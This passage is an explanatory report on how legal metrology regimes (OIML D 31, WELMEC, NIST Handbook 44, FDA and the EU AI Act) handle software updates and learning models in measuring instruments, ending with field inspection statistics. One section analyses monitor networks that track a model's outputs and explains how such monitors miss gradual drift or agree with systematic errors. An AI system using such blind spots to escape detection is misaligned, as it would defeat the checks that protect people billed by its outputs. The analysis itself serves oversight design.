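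The origin check also doesn't show that an authority has approved the version. OIML mentions elsewhere in D 31 that a trustworthy institution, such as the body that issues the certificate, could sign software. A camera that accepted only software signed by both the manufacturer and the authority could not install an unapproved version by this route. Requiring both signatures would cost little and would be worthwhile for any instrument that accepts updates over a network.

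A further condition is that a traced update must not affect existing parameters. How does this apply to a neural network's weights? OIML distinguishes between type-specific parameters, which are the same in every instrument of a type and form part of its software, and device-specific ones. If all cameras of a model run the same weights, a new set is a new version of the software, and the traced route seems to be open. If the manufacturer tunes the weights to the lighting at each depot, they are device-specific, and each camera should be verified after a change. (Weights that the camera changes by itself raise other problems.)

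An update can make an instrument's calibration wrong even if it changes no calibration parameters. Suppose a technician set a camera's scale factor to 0.500 mm per pixel, and the old network measured a 400 mm block correctly. The new network places each edge one pixel further out, so the block now measures 401 mm with the same scale factor. To detect this error, a laboratory should calibrate its specimen with the old version, install the update, and test the specimen without further adjustment. Recalibrating after the update would largely hide the error.

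The new network may also respond differently to the peculiarities of individual cameras. For example, a slightly blurred lens that had little effect on the old network might make the new one overestimate by 5 mm. Verification is skipped on the grounds that a camera's individual error stays the same when its software changes, but this is less certain for a learned model than for a program that adds up pulses. A laboratory could check it by testing the new version on images from, say, 20 cameras of different ages in working depots. OIML allows its committees to specify tests showing that traced updates leave legally relevant parameters unaffected, and this test would be a sensible one to add.

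Because the instrument loads the software before activating it, the manufacturer could also compare the two versions in use. For a week, both versions would measure each parcel, but only the old one would set the charges. If the results differed by more than 5 mm for 150 of 10,000 parcels, staff could pull those 150 off the belt and measure them by hand. This comparison misses errors that both versions share, so the camera would still need to measure objects of known size.

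### Europe leaves installation to its member states

Under the Measuring Instruments Directive, the manufacturer has to tell the notified body about software changes that may affect the instrument's conformity, and the body approves them in an addition to the certificate. The directive has no procedure for installing the new version on a meter already in use. Whether that is possible without a new verification depends on national law.

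The European guides therefore describe how to do a traced update but leave its legality to each country. In WELMEC's *Guide 7.2 Software Guide* (2023), Extension D applied to instruments that could download legally relevant software without anyone breaking a seal. Manufacturers had to include a sealable setting that disabled this function for countries that prohibit it, so the same meter could be updated by download in one country but need a technician's visit in another.

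Extension D had four requirements. The download and installation had to run automatically and leave the instrument's protection intact. The instrument had to check that the software was authentic, check that nobody had changed it in transmission, and keep a record. WELMEC's *Guide 7.3 Acceptable Solutions* (2026) replaces these requirements with a ready-made solution for risk classes B to D.

| | D 31 | Extension D | 2026 solution |
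|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring during the update | The update must not influence it inadmissibly | Stopped, unless correct measurement is guaranteed | Stopped |
| Repeated attempts | No limit stated | Reasonable limit | Limit within a given time interval |
| Full log | Delete the oldest entry or refuse the update | Refuse further downloads until someone breaks a seal (the guide's example) | Refuse if the update can't be recorded or earlier evidence would be lost |
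| Check that the software suits the instrument | Not listed separately | Required | Not listed separately |

The 2026 solution is stricter than D 31 about logs, since an instrument that follows it can't erase old evidence to make room for an update. Limiting the number of update attempts helps keep failures from filling the log. For water meters, installation may take no more than a minute unless the manufacturer takes additional measures. Water keeps flowing while the meter isn't counting, and at 20 litres a minute the supplier would lose up to 20 litres.

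Dropping the explicit check for suitability looks like a step back. A manufacturer might sell one camera for mounting 2.0 metres above the belt and another for 2.5 metres, each with its own network. Software for the first camera would pass the integrity and origin checks on the second, because the manufacturer signed it and nobody altered it. Extension D's example solution compared the instrument's type with a compatibility list attached to the software. An examiner could still ask for this comparison under the general duty to protect the software adequately.

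Manufacturers that design their own solution still have to meet core requirement R3. For software, WELMEC's *Guide 7.2 Software Guide* (2026) requires the record to identify the versions before and after the change, and the source if available. Examiners also have to carry out an update and check that nobody can alter earlier evidence or parameters during it.

### One sentence in Handbook 44

Since 2016, the general code of the US Handbook 44 has treated an update that changes "metrologically significant software" as a sealable event, according to NIST's *Section 1.10. General Code* (2026). Such an update must therefore break a seal or leave a record, just as a change to a calibration parameter must. The rule also covers older equipment, because it has no start date that limits it to new devices.

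The code doesn't specify how to load and check the software, or whether someone must test the device again before it returns to use. State law and the terms of the device's certificate have to settle both questions. The tighter error limits for new equipment apply to an official test within 30 days of a "major reconditioning or overhaul", but the code doesn't specify whether a software update can count as one. Replacing the parcel camera's whole network would arguably count, while correcting the spelling in a menu would not.

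Another provision gives manufacturers a reason to keep changes small. Many requirements in the handbook apply only to devices made after a certain date. If a manufacturer modifies a device so much that it needs a new certificate from the national type evaluation programme, the device must meet these newer requirements when it is evaluated.

Inspectors need to know which software version a device runs to apply any of this. All software-based devices made since 1 January 2022 must identify their current version. Among older devices, the requirement covers only those made since 2004 that run on general-purpose hardware. An inspector may therefore find an older built-for-purpose device with no version number to compare with the certificate.

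### Ride-hailing fares

A ride-hailing company can change its meter without touching any device in the car, because software on the company's servers calculates the fare from location data supplied by the driver's phone. Officials adopted a separate code for such systems in July 2017, and it first appeared in the 2018 edition of Handbook 44, according to NIST's *Taximeters*, the web page of the working group that drafted the code. The code is still tentative in the 2026 edition, meaning it is included for study and "not intended to be enforced".

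NIST's *Section 5.60. Transportation Network Measurement Systems* (2026) deals with changes in three provisions:

- The company must log any change to algorithms or code that has a metrological effect. The log need not go back more than a year.
- If an official asks, the company must explain the logged changes within two business days, unless the official allows more time.
- The system must allow officials to check that it complies with the code.

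There is no provision for announcing a change in advance or telling riders about it. The phone app must display its version, but that version may stay the same when the company changes the software on its servers.

Suppose a ride covers 10.2 km, partly through a tunnel where the phone loses its signal. The old software draws a straight line from the last point before the tunnel to the first point after it, and measures 10.0 km. The new software follows the road and measures 10.3 km. Both errors, about −2% and +1%, are within the proposed limit of 2.5%, but riders now pay 3% more for distance. An official would learn of the change only by asking for the log or noticing a difference in road tests.

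In those tests, an official drives a measured course of at least a mile, or drives an unmeasured course and compares the system with a calibrated instrument. If the result is outside the limit, the official repeats the test at least three times in the same place. Showing that the whole system is at fault takes at least three more tests, with different distances, places or conditions. The results apply to the software running on the servers that day, so a change the next morning could make them all out of date.

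The code also doesn't apply when a company charges a flat rate or doesn't use the actual time or distance to calculate the fare. A company that quotes a fixed price before the ride can therefore change its pricing model freely. That makes sense for a law about measurement, because the rider knows the price before agreeing to it. But a deployer that pays for each resolution learns the quantity only afterwards.

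This code comes closer to dealing with a hosted model than any other rule for conventional meters. Its change log and two-day deadline would be easy to adopt for the resolution count. A year is too short, though, if a billing dispute can start later than that. Advance notice would also let deployers compare the old and new versions while both are still running.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

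Learned models can change more often than an authority can examine them. In the United States, medical device manufacturers normally need a new decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But in December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

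The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, recommends three parts: a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, individually and together. The protocol includes how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model and decide whether the result is good enough. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use, and a change that doesn't fit the plan may need a new application.

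The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act takes a related approach to high-risk AI systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that affects its compliance and that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

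The European Union (2024) uses a similar test in its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it in the initial risk assessment and the product may no longer meet the security requirements. Repairs can count as maintenance if they affect neither compliance nor the intended purpose.

The American and European approaches differ in who approves the plan. The FDA reviews each plan and can reject it. Under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems do their own conformity assessment, so the same company may write the plan, assess it and later decide whether it covers a change. Self-assessment is a weak safeguard when the provider earns more from a higher reading. This requirement may also not apply, since a system for billing resolved cases would not normally be high-risk. Thiel sees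 a possible overlap between the Act and legal metrology in utility meters that are part of critical infrastructure.

A plan for the parcel camera could allow the manufacturer to retrain the network on new images, keeping the same inputs and design. Each new version would have to measure a set of boxes and bags with an average error of no more than 1 mm, and could not measure any type of parcel less accurately than before. The plan would not cover changing the rounding rule or adding the sender's account number as an input. Under D 31 the certificate would still have to list each version, but the authority could keep the list online and add a version as soon as its test report arrived.

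Such a plan needs protection against repeated attempts. Suppose a version that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer trains 20 such versions and tests them all, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The manufacturer should therefore have to report every version it tests, and the authority should supply some new objects each time. Each version should also be compared with the reference values, not just with the previous version. If each update could add as much as 1 mm to the previous version's error, six updates could make the camera 6 mm worse without any of them breaking the rule.

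With these precautions, such a plan would probably suit AI measurements better than fully approving every version. The authority would spend its time on the tests and limits, which matter for every later version, and the manufacturer could correct errors sooner. The plan works best where good reference values exist, as they do for parcels.

### Replacing the model behind the resolution count

Suppose a vendor bills a deployer $0.99 for each resolved case and uses a language model to decide which cases are resolved. The vendor rents the model from an AI developer, the supplier. In a month with 10,000 conversations, the old model would mark 6,000 as resolved. The supplier replaces that model with a newer one, which would mark 6,400 of the same conversations as resolved. The customers and the agent's answers are the same, but the monthly bill goes up by $396.

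None of the regimes described so far clearly covers this count. The general code of NIST can apply to unclassified equipment where that is clearly appropriate, but its clause on charges for services refers to "weight or measure" and doesn't mention counts. If a legislature or a contract adopted one of the regimes, the replacement would need the following:

| Regime | Before the new model sets charges | Evidence of the change |
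|---|---|---|
| Verified update under D 31 | Approval, listing in the certificate and a new verification of the vendor's system | A broken seal and a new verification |
| Traced update under D 31 or the 2026 European solution | Approval, listing in the certificate, and automatic checks of integrity and origin | A log entry with both versions |
| Handbook 44, general code | Nothing specified beyond security for the change | A broken seal or an audit trail entry |
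| Ride-hailing code | Nothing specified | A log entry, and an explanation if an official asks |
| FDA-style plan | Tests under the plan, or a new application if the change falls outside it | Test records and an updated description |
| AI Act, if the system were high-risk | A new assessment if the modification is substantial | Updated technical documentation |

A new verification would require human readers to audit conversations, which takes days or weeks. The vendor could keep using the old model to count in the meantime, if the supplier keeps it available. A traced update would be hard to carry out as OIML describes it, because a vendor that rents its model has no file to check. Either the supplier would have to sign a statement of which model it runs, or the authority would have to approve the supplier's servers as part of the instrument.

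An FDA-style plan would have to specify in advance what kind of replacement is acceptable. The criterion "a newer model from the same supplier" is too broad, since that model may have a different design and training data. The plan could instead set limits on the results, such as the shares of wrong charges and missed resolutions in a fresh sample.

#### If the supplier gives no notice

Under D 31, the vendor would now be billing with unapproved software. Under WELMEC's 2026 guide, the vendor's system should stop presenting the count as valid, but it can do that only if it detects the change. If the vendor requests the model by a general name and the supplier points that name to a new model, the vendor's code, prompt and threshold stay the same, and its log has no entry for the change.

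The ride-hailing code has a similar gap. It covers changes made by the "manufacturer, distributor, or developer" of the measurement system. An AI developer that rents out a general model might reasonably say it is none of these, and the vendor can't log a change it doesn't know about. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The vendor could use such an agreement to get notice of new models, even if the Act doesn't apply to its system.

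Without notice, the deployer would see its resolution rate rise from 60% to 64%. With 10,000 conversations a month, chance is very unlikely to produce such a jump. But the agent might have improved or the customers might have asked easier questions, and the bill doesn't show why the rate rose.

Running both models on the same conversations would distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the vendor does this with 500 conversations and the models classify 40 differently. The new model counts 30 of these as resolved that the old model counted as unresolved, and the reverse is true for the other 10. The number of resolved conversations therefore rises by 20, or 4 percentage points. The margin of error is about 2.5 points, compared with 6 points for two separate samples of 500.

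People then need to read only the 40 conversations on which the models disagree. Say they find that:

- of the 30 newly counted as resolved, 12 really were and 18 were not
- of the 10 no longer counted, 7 had been wrong charges and 3 had been real resolutions

The new model makes 11 more wrong charges (18 − 7) and misses 9 fewer resolutions (12 − 3). Per 10,000 conversations, it would make 220 more wrong charges and miss 180 fewer resolutions. Of the extra $396, about $218 is for cases that weren't resolved and $178 is for real resolutions that the old model would have missed. These amounts are rough because they come from so few conversations, but they give the deployer grounds to dispute part of the increase and the vendor grounds to defend the rest.

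The comparison is possible only while the old model is still running, or if the vendor kept the old model's labels for conversations that the new model can also read. A contract should therefore require the vendor to request a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one, to give notice of a replacement, and to run both versions side by side for at least one billing period. Suppliers eventually retire even fixed versions.

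The contract could also treat an unannounced change like a broken seal. Until an audit is complete, the vendor would bill at the average resolution rate from the three months before the change, and the parties would settle the difference afterwards. It is reasonable for the vendor to carry the risk of a change made by its supplier, because it chose the supplier and can negotiate with it, which the deployer can't.

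## Models that keep learning in use

In every update described so far, somebody prepared the new software outside the instrument. A learned model can also change by itself. Suppose depot staff measure 40 parcels a day by hand, and the parcel camera trains its network overnight on their results. By morning the network has new weights that no laboratory has tested. A carrier with 400 such cameras would soon have 400 different networks.

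### How D 31 admits learning

OIML allows models to keep learning in use, under certain conditions. A dynamic module has a predefined set of parameters, and only their values may change in use. In the camera, the network's layers and the connections between them stay the same, while the weights change. The definition covers only device-specific parameters, not the type-specific ones, which the authority fixes at type evaluation for every instrument of a type.

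Once each camera adjusts its own copy of the shared weights, those weights become device-specific, so the manufacturer has to decide before approval which weights may change. For example, it could freeze the layers that find edges and let only the last layer learn.

D 31 treats these changing parameters as part of the software, so the instrument must log every change in its audit trail. The log also records the source of each change, such as the learning facility (the part of the software that does the training), so an inspector can distinguish a learned change from one a technician typed in. Recording the source is meant to let the instrument keep learning without a new verification each time, where national law allows that.

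OIML gives an example for a neural network with a fixed structure:

1. A version number identifies the structure and the rest of the software.
2. A hash over all the weights, in a fixed order, identifies the current weights.
3. Whenever the weights change, the instrument calculates a new hash and logs it.
4. The instrument keeps the file of weights behind each hash for as long as national law requires, or an external store does so if the instrument lacks space.
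5. Whoever holds the file makes it accessible on request.

The certificate can list the version number but not the hashes of future weights. An inspector can therefore check that the camera's hash matches the latest log entry, but not that an authority has approved the weights now in use. OIML gives this example for the normal risk level and has no neural-network example for a raised one.

People affected by a reading should be able to see that a dynamic module helped to produce it. The displayed result has to include a short statement, marking or symbol, and stored and transmitted readings carry a mark too. OIML's sample record contains the value and unit, the time, the place, the instrument, a consecutive number and this mark. It doesn't contain the hash of the weights, so finding out which weights were used to measure a parcel means comparing the time of the reading with the log. Storing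 the hash with each reading would be more reliable, and at 32 bytes each, the hashes for a million readings would take up only 32 MB.

The manufacturer also has to explain how the instrument divides its resources between learning and measuring. A committee may require that learning doesn't inhibit or affect the measuring functions. This presumably means training must not delay or interrupt a measurement, since learning is meant to affect the results.

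### Testing a model that will change

A laboratory can run functional tests or inspect code only on a snapshot of the network, which may include its structure, its current weights and the history of weight changes. OIML advises examiners to test the snapshot under different circumstances. Because a good result applies only to the network as it was on the day of the test, the manufacturer has to document how to check instruments later. The certificate must also state the dynamic module's impact.

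An examiner could also test the learning itself. Suppose the laboratory lets a specimen learn from cardboard boxes for a week and then has it measure the shiny bags again. If the average error on bags has risen from 4 to 11 mm, the camera isn't safe to use in a depot that handles few bags. The risk is realistic because networks often get worse at old tasks when they train on new ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The laboratory could also enter some wrong hand measurements and see how much they change the results.

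Thiel notes that device-specific parameters already change often, for example through daily recalibration, without a new certificate or verification. Comparing retraining to recalibration is more convincing for paperwork than for accuracy. A scale recalibrates by weighing a known mass and correcting a single factor, so an engineer can calculate the effect at any other load. A night's training can change millions of model weights, and nobody can calculate how that affects the reading for a shiny bag.

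D 31 also treats device-specific parameters inconsistently. OIML recommends a verified update if a manufacturer sends one camera an improved set of its individual weights, but a log entry may be enough if the camera arrives at the same weights by learning. The learned change is probably riskier, because nobody has examined the weights first.

Learning can also introduce a bias. Thiel expects conformity assessment to detect machine learning that exploits the error limits in one party's favour. But an assessment before sale can't detect a bias that the camera acquires later. If depot staff re-measured only the parcels that looked undercharged, as they have reason to, nearly every correction would be upward, and the camera would learn to overestimate even though nobody had programmed it to. The training parcels should therefore be selected at random, as in an audit.

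European rules leave the position of such a camera unclear. According to Thiel, a change to the network's structure, such as an extra layer, may require recertification, and the Measuring Instruments Directive doesn't cover an individual instrument that changes its type-specific parameters by learning. In July 2025 he expected the European software guides to adopt D 31's new requirements shortly. The 2026 edition of WELMEC Guide 7.2 adopts the definitions of type-specific and device-specific parameters, but its terminology has no entry for dynamic modules or snapshots. The default risk class requires identical code. Whether a camera still meets that requirement after a night of learning depends on whether the examiner counts its weights as code or as device-specific parameters.

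### An experiment with pictures of vehicles

Some speed cameras also classify vehicles, because a truck may have a lower speed limit than a car. The class is a label, not a measurement in OIML's sense, but it determines which limit applies. In 2025, Esche, Ho and colleagues used this task to try out OIML's neural-network example in *Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules*. Esche works at PTB, Germany's national metrology institute.

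The pictures came from two public collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. There were 12,000 of cars and trucks and 1,200 of buses and motorcycles, each 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers trained CNN1, a network with six convolutional layers (a common design for images), on 500 pictures from each of the four classes and validated it on another 100 from each. They then retrained it four times, adding 1,000 pictures each time. The added pictures were presumably of cars and trucks, because the first round had used all the pictures of buses and motorcycles.

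To apply OIML's method, they described the network's structure in a string of letters and numbers, and calculated a SHA-256 hash over its weights. They compared this with a method of their own, in which a second network, the monitor, learns to predict the first:

1. During a stabilisation period, the monitor receives the pictures and the labels that the first network gives them, but not the correct labels. It trains on these pairs while the first network stays unchanged.
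2. The monitor then predicts a label for each new picture, and the program calculates how often the two networks agree over a sliding window of recent results.
3. If agreement stays above a threshold, the monitor also trains on the new pairs.
4. If agreement falls below the threshold, the program sends a warning to everyone concerned. In the experiment, the threshold allowed a decrease of 3% from the monitor's initial accuracy.

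The researchers also tried the two methods on three other networks. CNN2 had twice as many neurons in each layer as CNN1 and learned the same four vehicle classes. CNN3 had the same structure as CNN1 but learned to recognise horses, birds, cars and trucks. They used ResNet50, a much deeper standard network, to test whether the monitor could learn to predict a network with an unfamiliar structure.

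| Network | Structure string | Hash | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN1, retrained four times | Unchanged | New each time | No alarm |
| CNN2, replacing CNN1 | New | New | No alarm |
| CNN3, replacing CNN1 | Same as CNN1 | New | Alarm, with agreement below 40% |
| ResNet50 | New | New | 76.95% agreement after stabilisation |

The hash method recorded every change but not how much it mattered. The evidence looks the same whether CNN1 has been trained on another 1,000 pictures of vehicles or replaced by a network that detects horses. The structure string doesn't help, because CNN1 and CNN3 have the same one. To find out what changed, somebody has to load the stored weights and test them.

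The monitor flagged the network that looked for horses, but this was an easy case. It raised no alarm when CNN2 was introduced, which Esche and colleagues consider acceptable because CNN2 did the same job. They also acknowledge that the monitor misses gradual changes. None of their cases was designed to make a network slowly worse at recognising vehicles, which is probably what an authority would most want to detect. In the ResNet50 test, the monitor's output differed from the network's on nearly one picture in four even when nothing had changed.

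They did not separately test instruments that each learn from their own data. They argue that the results carry over because neither method depends on where the training data came from. This argument is reasonable for detecting a change, though each instrument would need its own log and stored weights.

### How much storage the snapshots need

Esche and colleagues conclude that OIML's method is workable if somebody has access to the weights, but that it needs a lot of memory. CNN1 has 1,153,114 parameters, and each stored version took 92.83 MB. CNN2 has 4,591,642 parameters, and each version took 370.92 MB. Both used about 80 bytes per parameter, whereas a 32-bit number, a common format for weights, needs 4. In that format, a version of CNN1 would take 4.6 MB. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Writing the weights out as decimal text might account for about 20 of the 80 bytes.

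The format matters a lot for larger models. The table assumes that the model changes every night and that somebody keeps each version for a year.

| Model | One version at 80.5 bytes per parameter | One version at 4 bytes | A year at 4 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN1 (1.15 million parameters) | 92.8 MB | 4.6 MB | 1.7 GB |
| Parcel camera (25 million, invented) | 2.0 GB | 100 MB | 36.5 GB |
| Language model (70 billion, invented) | 5.6 TB | 280 GB | 102 TB |

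At 4 bytes, a year of snapshots from 400 parcel cameras takes 14.6 TB, which fits on a single large hard disk. At 80.5 bytes, it would take about 294 TB. For the language model, a vendor could keep the main weights fixed and train only a small add-on. If the add-on had a thousandth of the parameters, a year of nightly versions would take about 102 GB, plus one copy of the main weights.

Storage is therefore a weak objection to OIML's method for instruments the size of the camera. A stronger objection is the work of using the stored files. Esche and colleagues point out that the method leaves inspectors and market surveillance authorities to establish whether a stored set of weights measures within the legal limits.

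A file of weights may also be an incomplete snapshot. A vendor's system for counting resolved cases might save conversations that staff have corrected, and add those most similar to each new conversation to the language model's input. Its labels would then change from day to day while the hash of the weights stayed the same. A snapshot of this system has to include the saved conversations.

### What a log can prove

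Software can check a long log for forbidden events. At Japan's national metrology institute, Okamoto (2026), in *Checking audit trails for measuring instruments using runtime verification*, expressed requirements based on D 31 as logical formulas and used a program to test logs against them. For a scale, one formula is, in simplified form,

G ¬ change("Zero AD")

G means "at every later moment" and ¬ means "not". "Zero AD" is the signal value that the scale's electronics produce when nothing is on it, so the formula requires that nobody ever changes this value. In one log, the scale entered maintenance mode and 32 seconds later the value changed from 450 to 534, so the program marked the log as a failure. Another forbidden scenario was a software update without the user's consent. Okamoto generated the logs from a simplified design, so the results show that the checking works, but not that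 a real instrument would log everything it should.

When a camera learns in use, a log entry with two hashes proves that the learning facility changed the weights at 02:14. The entry would look the same whether the average error on bags had fallen from 9 mm to 3 mm or risen to 15 mm. An authority could make the log more useful by requiring a test on reference objects before new weights take effect. A program like Okamoto's could then check the log for a passed test before every change. The evidence of accuracy would still come from the test, because the log would show only that it took place.

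### Agreement with a monitor

High agreement between the monitor and the model doesn't show that either is right. If the model labels every bus as a truck, a good monitor will learn to do the same. The two would agree on every bus, but a bus driver could still get a fine based on the wrong speed limit.

The monitor misses gradual drift because it keeps training on the model's latest results. Suppose 2% of the labels change in each window and the monitor adapts every time. After 20 windows, as many as 40% could have changed without an alarm. A monitor that stopped learning would detect the drift, but it would also raise an alarm when the model improved.

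This kind of monitoring needs only inputs and outputs, so a deployer could use it on a resolution count without access to the vendor's model. With two possible labels, let *d* be the share of conversations whose label changes, and *a* the share of those on which the monitor agreed with the old label. Then

fall in agreement = *d* × (2*a* − 1)

In the earlier example of a supplier replacing the model, 8% of the labels changed and the bill rose by $396. If the monitor had agreed with the old label in 90% of those cases, overall agreement would fall by 6.4 percentage points, enough to trigger an alarm at a 3-point margin. But labels are most likely to change in doubtful cases, which are also hard for the monitor to predict. If it had agreed with the old label in only 60% of them, overall agreement would fall by 1.6 points and the deployer would get no warning.

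A narrower margin would produce more false alarms. If the true agreement is 90% and each window contains 250 results, chance alone causes a fall of 3 points or more in about 6% of windows. Esche and colleagues recognise that their settings may not work for other tasks and that image classification suits their method particularly well. They also note that monitoring takes about as much computing as the model itself, although it can run later on stored data.

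A monitor is still useful for prompting further checks, especially when the vendor or its supplier controls the model. A sudden drop gives the deployer a reason to have people read a sample of conversations. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence and shouldn't replace regular audits.

### Reference values while the model learns

Staff could check the parcel camera directly each morning by running 30 objects of known size along the belt, which takes three minutes at ten a minute. If the errors were within the limits, the new weights would take effect; otherwise, the camera would go back to the last snapshot that passed. Staff would have to keep the test objects out of the training data. An occasional random sample of real parcels would show whether the 30 objects were still representative.

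A verified instrument can also supply reference values during normal work. *Preserving Legal-Metrology Integrity in AI-Assisted Logging* (Kamada, 2026) describes a recycling line at a Japanese scale company where workers and a robot pick out contaminants and drop them into bins on verified scales. The difference between the readings before and after each drop gives the object's mass. The system pairs each mass with a picture of the object, and the company has used these pairs to train a model that estimates mass from images.

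Data flow only from the scale to the recording system, so the AI can't influence the weighing. The model's estimates carry a label that distinguishes them from the scale's readings, and the proposed record format includes a hash of the model snapshot. Making sure that a picture and a mass belong to the same object is difficult, and a wrong pair would teach the model a wrong value, so the system records how it linked them. Kamada makes no claim about the accuracy of the resulting models and withholds the performance figures as commercially sensitive.

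This arrangement keeps the learning model outside the legally controlled measurement. That isn't possible for a parcel camera whose network does the measuring, but a carrier could borrow the idea by sending one parcel in 200 through a slower, verified instrument. The carrier could train the network on some of those results and reserve the rest for testing.

### The revision of D 31

The project group behind D 31 decided to finish the 2023 edition quickly so that guidance on new technologies would be available, and several countries wanted another revision to start immediately. The proposal for that revision, OIML's *Revision of D 31:2023 General requirements for software-controlled measuring instruments* (2023), is mainly about making the document easier to use. The revision would put the choices that committees have to make into a single clause, group the technical requirements by what they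 protect, split clauses that contain several requirements, and separate requirements more clearly from explanations. It might also add diagrams.

The proposal lists no changes to the rules on dynamic modules, but its item on what to do when an audit trail is full does affect them. A camera that learns every night would fill a log of 1,000 entries in less than three years. Deleting the oldest entries would remove the evidence of which model weights the camera used to measure older parcels, and refusing further changes would stop the learning.

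The work is behind schedule. The proposal planned a first committee draft for October 2024 and a second for June 2025, but according to OIML's *TC5/SC2 Software*, the committee's project page, the first draft appeared on 22 July 2025. A 2026 presentation by Delak listed the revision at the second draft. OIML posted draft 2.1 on 19 October 2026, with comments due by 9 November. Esche runs the committee's secretariat, so the people revising the text should know the results of the vehicle experiment.

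OIML may publish guidance on AI before the next edition of D 31. In October 2025, its governing committee approved a new group to write online guidance on AI in legal metrology. According to OIML (2026), the group will cover AI in measurement and in related processes and services, including terminology, regulation, examples and risks. The group wants to work closely with the D 31 project. It could recommend a test on reference objects before learned changes take effect.

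## What field inspections find

Approval tests, seals and update logs should keep an instrument accurate in use. To find out whether they do, an inspector has to go to the instrument and measure something with it.

### An inspection at the pump

At a fuel station, the inspector usually starts with what is visible. The software identification should match the certificate, the seals should be intact, and the event counter should still show the value marked at the last verification.

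Next the inspector takes out the measuring can, fills it once and empties it. Laboratories calibrate these cans wet, because a thin film of liquid stays inside after every emptying. The inspector then runs 20 litres into the can at full flow and reads the level in its narrow neck. If the display shows 20.00 litres and the can holds 19.96, the error is +0.04 litres, and the pump passes under the US limit of 0.10 litres for pumps in use. A slow delivery follows, since some meters lose accuracy at low flow. Afterwards the fuel goes back into the station's tank. (The readings are invented.)

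Inspecting a shop scale takes less equipment. The inspector checks that the empty scale shows zero, tests it with known weights at several loads, and moves one of the weights towards each corner of the pan, because shop assistants don't always place goods in the middle.

The consequences of failing an inspection depend on the country and the size of the error. Measurement Canada, the federal agency for trade measurement, may ask the owner to repair the device within 14 days. It can take the device out of use until it is repaired if the error is significant and customers get less than they paid for. Warning letters and fines are also possible. In the Brazilian state of São Paulo, inspectors who see signs of fraud seize the pump's electronic components and close the pump, according to Visão Oeste's *Posto em Osasco cobrava por volume de combustível maior* (2026). The station then has ten days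 to file a defence.

### How often inspectors come

Canada sets inspection intervals by trade and device. Justice Canada's *Weights and Measures Regulations* allow five years between inspections for devices in food shops, two years for those in downstream petroleum, and one year for forestry scales. Dairy bulk meters need an inspection every year and dairy weighing machines every two years, according to Measurement Canada's *Mandatory examination frequencies by sector and device type*. Before the intervals became compulsory, Measurement Canada ran a voluntary scheme with intervals of two years for petrol pumps and one year for propane dispensers at service stations.

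Service providers authorised by Measurement Canada, rather than government inspectors, do most of this work. In eight sectors, owners must have a provider inspect each device on schedule. The agency monitors the market and sends late owners a notice giving them 14 days to get the inspection done.

In 2025 Brazil's national metrology institute, Inmetro, extended the validity of a taximeter's verification to two years as part of a programme to reduce bureaucracy. Longer intervals between verifications save owners money, but an error can affect bills for longer before anyone notices it.

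### Routine inspections in Canada and Wisconsin

Measurement Canada's *Device inspections and measurement compliance rates* has the newest Canadian figures, covering about 206,000 devices inspected in 2025. Wisconsin's Department of Agriculture, Trade and Consumer Protection (DATCP) publishes a one-page summary, *Annual Statistics*. For most devices, it gives one rate for all errors and another that leaves out errors in the customer's favour, so comparing the two shows whom the errors favoured.

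| Devices inspected in 2025 | Number | Failed | Failed at the customer's expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, retail petroleum | 135,771 | 3% | – |
| Canada, retail food | 44,107 | 3% | – |
| Canada, fishing | 5,797 | 8% | – |
| Canada, grain and field crops | 4,555 | 11% | – |
| Canada, wholesale petroleum | 5,231 | 13% | – |
| Wisconsin, petrol pumps | 33,809 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Wisconsin, retail scales | 8,461 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
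| Wisconsin, meters on delivery trucks | 470 | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Wisconsin, liquefied petroleum gas | 633 | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Wisconsin, vehicle scales | 654 | 18.3% | – |

In Wisconsin, about 370 petrol pumps gave too much fuel and about 135 gave too little. DATCP reported that in 2024 pumps gave customers an average of 0.19 tablespoons too much per gallon, about 0.07%, or 15 millilitres on a 20-litre fill. Worn fuel meters usually let some fuel through uncounted, so these errors look more like the result of wear than of manipulation. Most of the truck meters' errors went against the customer, which is less reassuring.

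Devices in wholesale trades fail more often than those in shops and at petrol stations. The failure rates may understate how much this matters, since one wholesale meter handles far more money than one petrol pump. But a business buying in bulk can afford to check its deliveries, which is one reason authorities have concentrated on retail customers.

The Canadian percentages imply that roughly 7,800 devices failed in 2025. Measurement Canada issued only 693 notices for inaccurate devices, less than one for every ten failures, presumably because the service provider corrects most devices on the spot. The agency also sent 1,268 warning letters to owners who had missed an inspection or a repair deadline, and fined 54 who ignored the letters. In 2024 it had sent 753 letters and imposed three fines. The compliance rate for retail petroleum was 97% in both years, so it doesn't yet show any effect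 of the tougher enforcement. Trends in some other trades are hard to judge because the 2024 table lists exactly 25,868 devices for both retail food and fishing, and one of those figures is probably a copying mistake.

The Canadian sample covers nearly all devices due for inspection, regardless of owner. DATCP doesn't explain how it chose its pumps, but it visited 5,767 businesses in a year, so most visits were probably routine.

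### Special operations in Mexico and Brazil

Mexico's federal consumer agency, Profeco, ran a special operation at fuel stations in 2025 with the agency for energy safety and the environment. By late November they had visited 202 stations in 29 states. Profeco had taken 756 measuring instruments out of service and filed 39 criminal complaints, according to Vocero, a Mexican news site. The operation also closed 147 stations, but many of the closures probably had nothing to do with measurement, because the environmental agency orders closures and also checks permits.

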